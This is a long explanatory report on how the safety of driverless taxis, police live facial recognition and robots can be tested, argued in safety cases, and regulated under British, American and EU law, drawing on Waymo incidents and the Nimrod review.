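$$n=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

For 95% confidence, testers need to drive about three times the average distance between failures without a failure, because $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher than theirs. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles would be enough.

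The same rule works for other machines. To show that home robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a company would need to run them for three million hours without one. That would take 1,000 robots about four months, running day and night.

One death during the test raises the required test distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to 275 million, but they include at least one fatal crash.

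It takes many more miles to show an improvement. If human drivers have a rate $\lambda_0$ and the new cars a lower rate $\lambda$, the distance needed to detect the difference 80% of the time, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

The table gives the distances calculated in 2016 by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*.

| What the test would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
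|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. For a 10% improvement, the threshold in RAND's early-release policy, the formula gives about 51 billion miles. A company could therefore release a car honestly believing it is 10% safer and be wrong, and people might die for years before there was enough data to reveal the mistake.

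These distances are underestimates because they were calculated as if the human rate were constant and known exactly. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The distances for injuries are much shorter, which is why Waymo can show a large reduction in injury crashes while its record on deaths remains inconclusive.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

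The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts from about 3.15 million faces give a rate of 3.2 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 5.8 per million. The interval is wide because ten is a small number, and another year with the same cameras and crowds might easily produce six or fifteen. These figures are still good evidence that false alerts are rare across the whole crowd.

The average rate of 3.2 false alerts per million faces is weak evidence about small groups within the crowd. If 2% of the faces belonged to members of one ethnic group, cameras would have scanned about 63,000 faces from that group. Even if none had triggered a false alert, the rule of three would only show that the group's rate was below about 48 per million, 15 times the average. To show that its rate was no higher than the average, police would need to scan nearly a million faces from that group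 without a false alert.

The rule also gives a minimum size for tests of missed matches. To show with 95% confidence that a camera misses no more than 5% of wanted people, testers would have to send at least 59 volunteers past it, and it would have to find every one. If it missed any, they would need more volunteers.

### Is the camera needed at all?

A driverless taxi can be compared with the human driver it replaces to see which is safer. Live facial recognition has no such human counterpart, because police without a camera van wouldn't send officers to compare every passer-by with 17,000 photographs. The relevant comparison is with not using the camera, so two other tests apply. Its use is necessary if police couldn't achieve the same aim in a less intrusive way, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the effect on everyone scanned.

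If a van scanned 30,000 faces in a day and led to eight arrests, police would have scanned 3,750 faces per arrest. But if officers would have found five of those people within a month by visiting their homes, the van only made those five arrests happen sooner. It added three arrests, or one for every 10,000 faces scanned. Published arrest totals don't show how many arrests were additional. Police could estimate this by randomly choosing which suitable days to use the van, then comparing arrests and crimes on days with and without it.

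Accuracy still matters, because a wrongful stop is one of the harms. But a camera that never made a mistake could fail both tests, for example if it scanned a whole shopping street to find one person whose address police already had. The answer also depends on who is on the watchlist, because finding a missing child justifies more intrusion than finding someone who has overstayed a visa.

Retrospective searches are partly an exception, because detectives used to circulate a suspect's picture and ask whether anyone recognised him. It is fair to ask whether software names the wrong person more often than that method did. A school considering a gun detector should compare it with metal detectors and with having neither.

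### Updates, new cities and shared errors

All these calculations assume that future driving will resemble the test, but software updates break that assumption. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a major new version every eight weeks, each version drives only 32 million miles, about a ninth of the 275 million the test requires. The company then has to argue that the new software is similar enough to the old for the earlier miles to count. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a new prediction method that made the earlier miles a poor guide.

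A new city raises a similar problem, because millions of safe miles in Phoenix are weak evidence of how a fleet will handle black ice in Boston. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles but only 1 million in snow, its safety record in snow covers 1 million miles. A police force has the same problem when it moves a camera from a well-lit shopping street to a dark station entrance, or replaces a watchlist of 4,000 people with one of 40,000.

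The formulas also treat failures as independent, but cars with the same software often fail together. Waymo's 16 entries into closed motorway lanes happened on four days, so they are closer to four independent events than to 16. With 16 independent events, the true rate could plausibly be 0.6 to 1.6 times the observed rate, while with four it could be 0.3 to 2.6 times.

Errors in face matching can be linked too. A commuter who resembles someone on the watchlist may set off the same false alert many times, so testers learn less from a million scans of regular commuters than from a million scans of different people.

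### Simulation

In a simulator, engineers can run billions of miles cheaply and make dangerous events more common than they are on real roads. If a driver cuts in dangerously on one real trip in 100,000, engineers can make it happen on one simulated trip in ten and count each resulting crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is correct on average, provided they know how often cut-ins happen on real trips. If cut-ins are five times as common as they assumed, the estimated rate of these crashes will be a fifth of the true rate.

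Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used this method to estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than they could by simulating ordinary traffic. They checked that both methods gave the same answer. This validates the shortcut, but the simulated traffic still has to be checked against real roads.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, tests how realistically models simulate traffic. Entrants' models take the start of a real traffic recording and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers then score how well the simulated speeds, distances and collisions match what happened. Most of the recordings show normal driving, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model accurately simulates how people behave just before a crash.

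Companies also use simulation to compare their software with people. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, reconstructed fatal collisions and compared the company's software with a model of how a human driver would respond. Researchers can validate such a model by checking its reaction times against recordings of real drivers in near-crashes. But like Waymo's claim about the girl hit in Santa Monica, this comparison doesn't account for a driver who would have slowed down earlier.

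### Test tracks and near misses

On a closed course, testers can send a dummy pedestrian in front of a real car hundreds of times without risk to anyone. The dummy has to resemble a person on radar and lidar as well as on camera, and international standards specify how. Testers also need to check whether good results on the track lead to fewer crashes on the road.

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), the IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without it, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night. IIHS had been testing the systems in daylight. Those tests measured a real benefit but missed the night-time conditions in which many pedestrians die, and IIHS then added a night test.

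Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they give results sooner. A standard measure is time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds left. Engineers can count how often the time falls below, say, 1.5 seconds, or fit a curve to the shortest times and extrapolate to estimate how often it would reach zero, which is a crash.

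To validate near misses as a measure of safety, researchers have to show that they predict crashes. An American study that recorded about 100 cars for a year captured 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo et al., 2010) found that the two were strongly related. But those drivers were human, and people often have near misses and crashes for the same reasons, such as looking away from the road. Software can fail without any near misses. For example, the Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had nothing to collide with. A company would therefore need to show that near misses predict crashes for its own cars, which it can do only after some crashes.

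Koopman and Widen have similar doubts about using minor crashes to predict deaths, as Waymo has done, because the ratio of minor to fatal crashes may differ between software and human drivers.

### Staged release

A company can also start with a few cars in easy conditions and expand only if the results are good. On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in cars running software from the British company Wayve, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). These rides show how safe the car and driver are together. To estimate how safe the software would be alone, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the driver's interventions, so they again need to validate the simulator.

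Each stage of a release can test the predictions from the previous one. Suppose simulation predicts one injury crash per million miles, and the first stage covers 2 million miles. The company would expect two crashes and might decide to stop the release if there are six or more. If the prediction is right, that would happen less than 2% of the time. But if the true rate is twice the prediction, the rule would stop the release only about 21% of the time. A small first stage can therefore catch a car that is far more dangerous than predicted, but it will often miss one that is twice as dangerous.

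Bloomfield and Rushby explain how much the evidence from failure-free operation depends on what engineers know beforehand. If a system has run for a certain time without failing, and they know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. If they were already 95% confident that it had no faults, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long again. Each year's operation then provides evidence for a larger following year. The first users still face the most uncertainty, so the risk at that stage must already be tolerable.

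Aircraft engineers get that prior confidence by examining the design in detail. They can't rely on testing alone, because they aim for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years to test with one aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an examination infeasible for neural networks. They recommend adding simpler systems that engineers can examine in the traditional way and that can stop the car if the network makes a mistake. This only partly solves the problem for driverless cars, because a system that brakes for pedestrians must first recognise them, which usually requires another neural network.

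## What should a safety case contain, and who should check it?

Mileage, simulation and track tests all leave gaps, so a company that wants to run driverless taxis has to combine their results in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A good safety case also records what would prove it wrong. Someone with nothing to gain from the result should check the evidence, because organisations sometimes write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made.

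### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the taxi stops for school buses", and a context that limits the claim to particular streets, hours and software. It also contains evidence, such as test results, driving logs or inspection records, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. If a taxi has stopped for a bus 200 times on a test track, the argument has to include reasons to expect that it would also stop on a wet street with a lorry blocking half the view. The worked case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the assumptions behind each step from evidence to claim separately, which makes them easier to question.

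A safety case should also list defeaters, meaning anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A wind gauge in a sheltered spot would undermine that claim even if the drone worked perfectly. Defeaters can also emerge long after approval, during an audit or routine maintenance.

Small doubts add up. If the top claim depends on $n$ sub-claims, and an assessor thinks sub-claim $i$ has a chance $d_i$ of being false, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as

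$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

If an assessor has a 5% doubt about each of five sub-claims, confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. To be sure of reaching 95%, the assessor would have to reduce each doubt to 1%.

Safety cases developed in industries where one failure can kill many people. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator be required to show how it controlled the main hazards on its own installation, instead of just following general rules.

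### Requirements that nobody can fully write down

Engineers can write in one line that a train door must stay shut while the train is moving, then trace every circuit and line of code that could open it. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising a child, who may be wearing a costume or standing half hidden behind a bin. Developers train a model on examples instead, so their choice of examples becomes part of the requirement. The model's errors are also hard to foresee, because it may recognise a thousand children and miss the next one for no reason an engineer can find.

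Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, show how engineers can turn a broad need into a testable requirement. In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a rule that no box it draws around a pedestrian in an image may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

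Engineers can test that rule, but a model that misses a pedestrian doesn't break the rule, because it draws no box. They need another rule for how many pedestrians the model may miss, and probably others for how early it must detect them and in what light. Even a long list of rules may leave out something that matters on the road.

In his Robohub article, Winfield also pointed out that engineers have traditionally certified systems on the assumption that they will never change. Even if a company stops its model from learning on the road, it will still replace the model in software updates, so the safety case has to cover those updates too.

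### A safety case for taxis near schools

A company might make this top claim: "Near schools in this city, our taxis put children at no more risk than careful and competent drivers would." The context would specify the software version, the streets, the weather and the number of remote assistants on duty. The table outlines the rest of the safety case.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
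|---|---|---|
| The taxi stays stopped while a school bus is loading | Share of stopped buses that taxis pass, checked against the buses' own cameras | More illegal passes than the company's stated limit allows |
| It passes queues and parked cars slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out | Speed logs from drop-off times; track tests with child-sized dummies | A log of a taxi passing a queue too fast to stop |
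| A remote assistant's mistake can't send it past a bus | Simulations in which the assistant gives a wrong answer | A taxi that passes a bus after a wrong answer |
| Software updates don't undo any of this | Full retests before each release, then results from the first few cars | A new version that passes its tests and does worse on the road |
| The company learns of failures and acts within a day | Drills; times between past reports and restrictions | A school that reports incidents the company had missed |

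These observations are realistic. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Waymo's taxis passed stopped buses, one hit a child who ran out from a school queue, and one drove past a bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

### If the taxis kept passing buses

Suppose the company's stated limit is one illegal pass per 10,000 stopped buses, and its taxis meet 3,000 stopped buses a week. A fleet exactly at the limit would illegally pass at least one bus in about a quarter of weeks, so one incident wouldn't show that the fleet had exceeded the limit. Three in a week would be strong evidence, because a fleet at the limit would have three or more in only about 0.4% of weeks.

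If the company then repairs the software and the repair passes its tests, but the taxis still pass buses too often, the sub-claim about buses is false. The company also has to drop the assumption, which its engineers may never have written down, that software able to handle replays of old failures will handle new ones on the road. It probably relied on the same assumption for its sub-claims about remote assistants and updates, so it would have to review those too.

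The argument would still fail despite the fleet's low overall crash rate, because the top claim is about children near schools. The company could narrow the claim by keeping its taxis away from schools while buses are loading, as Austin's school district asked Waymo to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats claims that hold only under such constraints as a separate type. The evidence for the narrower claim would be school timetables, map restrictions and location logs, and a taxi next to a loading bus would disprove it.

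To restore the original claim, the company would need to find the causes and then show that the new software met its limit. To show this with 95% confidence, its taxis would have to encounter about 30,000 stopped buses without passing any illegally. Its driverless taxis would be avoiding loading buses, so the company would have to collect that evidence with safety drivers on board.

### A shorter case for live facial recognition

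A safety case can cover more than physical injury. *E-LENS* (2025), for example, extends the method to ethical requirements. For a police camera, the top claim might be "Scanning this street today with this watchlist is accurate, fair and worth the intrusion."

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts are rare in every ethnic group, sex and age group | Tests at the threshold and watchlist length that police use | A group with far more false alerts than its share of the crowd would predict |
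| Everyone on the watchlist belongs there | A check of randomly chosen entries that morning | A stop based on a warrant that a court had already cancelled |
| Officers reject most false alerts | Known false matches that testers mix in with real alerts | Officers who approve most of the planted matches |
| The system deletes passers-by's templates at once | An outside inspector's search of the storage | A template that is still there |
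| Police need the camera to find these people | Arrests on randomly chosen days with and without it | Officers who find just as many without it |

The sub-claims depend on one another. If police add 10,000 names to the watchlist, the false-alert rate changes, so they need new evidence on accuracy. If the new names belong to people wanted for less serious matters, police also have to argue again that the scanning is necessary.

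British police already write two documents that supply parts of the safety case. A data protection impact assessment describes what data a system will use, the risks to people's rights and the measures meant to reduce those risks. It can also include the deletion rules and some of the argument about necessity. An equality impact assessment covers how a policy might affect people differently by race, sex, age or disability, so it should identify the groups that need separate accuracy tests.

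The police force that wants the camera normally writes both documents, and neither has to name a result that would make the force stop using it. The force can promise to delete templates without anyone checking the storage to confirm they are gone, or state that officers review every alert without measuring how many false alerts they reject. A data protection assessment for a driverless taxi can cover what happens to the video, but it provides no evidence that the car will brake in time.

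### What the standards cover

Carmakers have long used the ISO 26262 standard for hazards caused by faults, such as a broken brake sensor. Driverless cars can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. The San Antonio Waymo's software was working as designed when the car detected the floodwater and drove on. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. It requires engineers to look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual junction, and to reduce the risk from both known conditions and those they haven't yet found.

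ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles and covers safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring after release. AMLAS covers learned components in any autonomous machine. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers who follow it produce 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using AMLAS alone, because it takes the acceptable level of risk for the whole machine as given.

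UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole machine and the organisation that runs it, including maintenance and remote staff. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. A company could therefore follow it and still argue for a level of risk that the public would reject.

### Should engineers rely on the learned part?

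In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby argued that engineers should assure the whole system and rely less on its learned part. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe this as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". Separate checks on the learned part should ensure that no single failure can cause an accident. Near a school, one such check might be a speed cap taken from the car's map. Engineers can examine its code line by line, and the cap still works if the model fails to detect children.

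A speed cap can't make a self-driving car stop for a child, and a check that does so may itself need AI to detect the child. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making such a check different from the main software, so the safety case has to show that the check and the main software rarely miss the same child.

Ordinary street scenes are poor evidence that the checker catches what the main software misses, because the main software handles nearly all of them. Engineers need to test the checker on scenes where the main software failed. If the checker detected the child in all of 29 such scenes, chosen at random, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of the main software's misses. A company with good software may struggle to find 29 real failures, and simulated failures may not resemble real ones.

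AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, gives more weight to evidence about the model. It treats justified confidence in machine learning as a core part of the safety case, but lets engineers demand less of a model when a conventional component backs it up. Its disagreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is therefore narrower than it may seem. For a driverless taxi, Bloomfield and Rushby are right to put outside checks first, but evidence about the model is still essential wherever the check depends on another model.

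### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

The aircraft already had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had hidden the scale of this from its customer. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. A Ministry of Defence team later wrongly rated it as tolerable. QinetiQ, the company hired as the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A company whose taxis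 have driven hundreds of millions of miles could easily make the same assumption.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists twelve failings of military safety cases in general. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to ask what might make it unsafe. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator.

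Civilian safety cases have the same problem. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that nuclear safety cases should serve the organisations that run the sites and not be "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is now simplifying its guidance, as it explains in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The review also aimed for faster and cheaper construction, so its support for simpler safety cases wasn't based on safety alone.

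Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", and the Nimrod's history partly supports that view. BAE had listed the fatal hazard, and an adviser who read the reports and asked about the open items could have found it.

### Who has checked one?

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the full case with its evidence. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, explains how the company decides that its cars are safe enough to drive without a human. Waymo later claimed that no self-driving company had told the public so much about this process, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). In 2021, Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published the claims in its safety case framework, also without the full evidence. The Metropolitan Police publishes its policy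 and impact assessments for live facial recognition as separate documents rather than as one argument.

In November 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme met industry guidance and an international standard for safety cases. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo builds its argument in an orderly way, but not that the argument is correct, because Waymo's account doesn't mention the auditors rerunning tests or judging whether the cars were safe enough. Auditing the process instead of the substance is one of the twelve failings Haddon-Cave lists.

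TÜV SÜD also spent several days watching Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed industry practice. Two months after the announcement, an assistant wrongly told the car in Austin that the school bus's signals were off. A single mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but the public would have learned more if the auditors had sent assistants a few thousand test questions and published the error rate.

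A better audit would let the assessor see raw data, rerun a sample of the tests and interview the people who notice failures first, such as bus drivers and remote assistants. The regulator should choose the assessor even if the company pays, because a company can stop hiring an assessor who finds too many problems. The people who run a system can still help write its safety case, as Haddon-Cave advised, as long as somebody else tries to prove them wrong.

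Language models might help with the search for counter-evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to review a safety case for the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts the paths of other road users. The model produced the objection that two claims relied on the same testing logs, which might not be comprehensive enough to support both. The objection is sensible, but somebody still has to read the logs to check whether they support both claims.

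Companies can also start writthe safety argument before they decide whether to go ahead with a system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes developing the argument alongside the design of an automated car. The 2026 case that lists its assumptions separately covers an AI system for writing software, at a stage when managers are deciding only whether to fund more work. It sets out the controls and evidence that a later case for deployment would need, so the managers can still reject the project before spending much on it.

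The company should then publish its claims, test results and unanswered doubts, leaving out personal data and details that would help an attacker. Outsiders such as Austin's school district could compare the claim about buses with their own camera footage. After a serious incident, the company should identify which claim failed and stop any driving that depends on it until the assessor accepts a revised case.

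## What does the law require, who can stop a system, and who answers for harm?

Britain plans to require approval for self-driving cars before they carry people without a driver, while American makers certify their own vehicles and federal regulators step in later if they suspect a problem. The European Union bans most live facial recognition by police, but Britain has no specific law on it. When a machine injures someone, courts can divide responsibility between the company that made it and the people who used it.

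### Approval before use in Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or watching it. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and it must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its duties. If nobody in the car has to be ready to take the wheel, a licensed operator must also look after the journey, for example by dealing with breakdowns.

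A company commits a crime if it gives officials false safety information or withholds what they need, and its senior managers can be guilty too. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured in a related incident.

In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. Uber's current rides in London don't depend on it, because each car has a safety driver.

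### Certification by the maker in the United States

The maker of a car sold in the United States certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and attaches a certification label. No federal official approves the car before it goes on sale. NHTSA, the federal regulator, can buy cars and test them, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. A maker that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it.

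The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None tests whether software can take a car through a junction, so a robotaxi could meet every standard and still drive past a school bus.

The standards cause a different problem for cars without a steering wheel, because officials wrote many of them for vehicles with a human driver, who needs mirrors and a brake pedal. In 2022 Zoox certified that its purpose-built robotaxi, which has no manual controls, met the standards. NHTSA opened an investigation into that claim. In August 2025 it closed the investigation and exempted the vehicles from some of the standards. The exemption allowed Zoox to demonstrate the vehicles on public roads but did not cover a paid taxi service. Zoox also had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all the standards.

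In September 2026 an inquiry began into how Tesla had certified its Cybercab, a car designed without a steering wheel or pedals. A finding in Tesla's favour would show that the car meets the equipment rules but would provide very little evidence of how well it drives.

Approval puts the burden of proof on the company before anyone is at risk. If an official had asked what Waymo's cars did when they detected deep water, the answer might have revealed the flaw dating back to 2022. But officials mostly see tests the company thought to run, and nobody had thought of the combination of features that made Waymo's cars drive past buses. American practice also produced the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that now show Waymo's low rate of injury crashes, though people in the surrounding traffic bore the risk while the company accumulated those miles.

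Some states require their own permits, which also weakens the contrast. California's DMV decides which companies may run driverless cars and on which roads.

### United Nations rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, lets countries approve cars that keep their lane without the driver watching the road. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. It does not cover self-driving city taxis.

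In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft of much wider rules on automated driving and sent it to its parent forum, which had scheduled a vote for June. Under the draft, a company needs a safety management system, a safety case and a way to monitor its cars on the road. The working party prepared one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries, such as the United States, where makers certify their own. The United States could therefore adopt similar requirements without introducing approval before sale.

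### The European Union's limits on police cameras

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real and foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not burglary or shoplifting.

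Even then, the country must have its own law allowing such use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights.

The London police's watchlists would be very hard to fit into these exceptions. Breaching a court order, for example, is not on the list of crimes.

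The ban covers only live searches, which leaves a large gap. Police can record a street and search the video afterwards. The Act requires them to get approval for a retrospective search within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. This kind of search led police to Alvi Choudhury and Jalil Richardson.

Police don't have to follow the approval rule for retrospective searches yet. The rule is one of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply to biometric systems from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. The delay also covers Article 14's requirement that two people confirm a match. The ban on live use still applies.

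### What Britain has promised

British police use facial recognition under general laws on data protection, human rights and policing. On 4 November 2026, the government said it would replace this "patchwork" with a specific law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes rules for police and other public bodies, and a single oversight body to take over the work of several existing ones.

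The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police may use the technology only where intelligence suggests that wanted people could be present. This is much looser than EU law, because wanted people could be present on almost any busy street and the announcement does not mention a judge or a list of serious crimes. Biometric Update reported that in June a coalition of 12 civil liberties groups had asked for rules closer to the EU's, including independent approval of every deployment.

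The government also promised independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The results will depend on the threshold, as they did for the national police database. A useful rule would therefore have to state how large a gap between groups is acceptable and require police to use the threshold that passed.

Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes the new regulator as having "the power to pause deployments". Under the Home Office's weaker wording, the regulator could take enforcement action in extreme cases where a force breaks the rules, and this might lead to a court injunction. Leaving the decision to a judge protects police from a hasty regulator but could take weeks. By comparison, California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from motorways six days after three of them entered a closed section of road.

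William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan and called for urgent legislation. His reservations in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) are mostly about missing detail. He asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the regulator will have enough money. He also asks which safeguards Parliament will put in the law itself and which the government will leave to a code of practice. Webster had seen police forces use live cameras in different ways, and a vague code might leave those differences in place.

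By late November 2026, the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain these rules. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said on 18 November that it would go before Parliament in the spring, according to LBC's *Police forces in England and Wales to be restructured into local commands*. A week later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, asking what governance would keep its use proportionate. They are taking written evidence until 3 February, according to the committee's *New inquiry* (2026), and could influence the bill before it becomes law.

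The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to police in England and Wales. Thirteen of the 43 forces had used live facial recognition by June 2026.

### Shops

Shops can scan customers' faces and compare them with a private watchlist. Facewatch, the best-known British supplier, alerts staff when someone on its list walks in. Nobody needs a warrant or a conviction to put a customer on such a list. In 2025, staff told a woman in Manchester to leave two branches of Home Bargains because she was on a watchlist for stealing toilet rolls, which she had not done. The software had recognised her correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the mistake.

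The government has promised a separate code of practice for businesses. According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the bill would make the rules for private use consistent with those for police "where this is appropriate". She did not say where that would be. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, wants a mandatory code and "a very high bar" for anyone outside law enforcement. Facewatch's chief executive welcomed the plan, while Webster asks how anyone will enforce it.

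A voluntary code would have the least effect on the shops that most need one. Data protection law does apply to them, and regulators have sometimes enforced it forcefully. Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning shoppers to find people whom courts had banned from its stores. Britain's regulator was more lenient with Facewatch. After the company made changes, the regulator decided in 2023 that it had a legitimate purpose.

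### Robots after January 2027

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive. For most machines, the maker will still check its own product and declare that it meets the rules. But the regulation requires an outside assessment for some machines that use machine learning to keep people safe, such as a robot whose learned software decides when to stop for a person.

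The wording refers to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a model that keeps learning in someone's home, but it may not cover one that the maker froze after training, even though the frozen model's errors are just as hard to foresee.

Makers will also have to consider the stress a robot can cause people working near it, and keep records of changes to safety software. Autonomous mobile machines must let a supervisor receive information remotely and stop them where the risks require it. This rule covers the machine's design, so it doesn't set how many robots one supervisor may watch, which was the weak point in Starship's account of the Tallinn collision.

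The regulation will not apply to most robot vacuums because it excludes household appliances already covered by electrical safety law. It will apply to many robots used in public, including some for which standards bodies have not finished a safety standard.

### Who has to report, and who can stop the machine

| Machine | Who has to report | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi in California | The company reports crashes to NHTSA and the state | The DMV can suspend permits; NHTSA can order a recall |
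| Self-driving car in Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The responsible company gives officials the safety data they require | The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| Police face camera in England | The force reports serious data breaches to the data protection regulator | The force itself, the regulator or a court |
| Robot on sale in the EU from January 2027 | The maker tells national authorities if it presents a risk | Those authorities can order it off the market |

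American companies must report a driverless car crash to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, within five days if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag goes off, or someone dies or goes to hospital. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. No similar rule exists for delivery robots or school gun detectors.

People close to the danger often have no power to stop it. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding buses, because Texas has barred local authorities from regulating automated driving since 2017. A 2025 state law lets the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles authorise and suspend driverless services.

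Ordinary traffic enforcement was also designed for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation instead.

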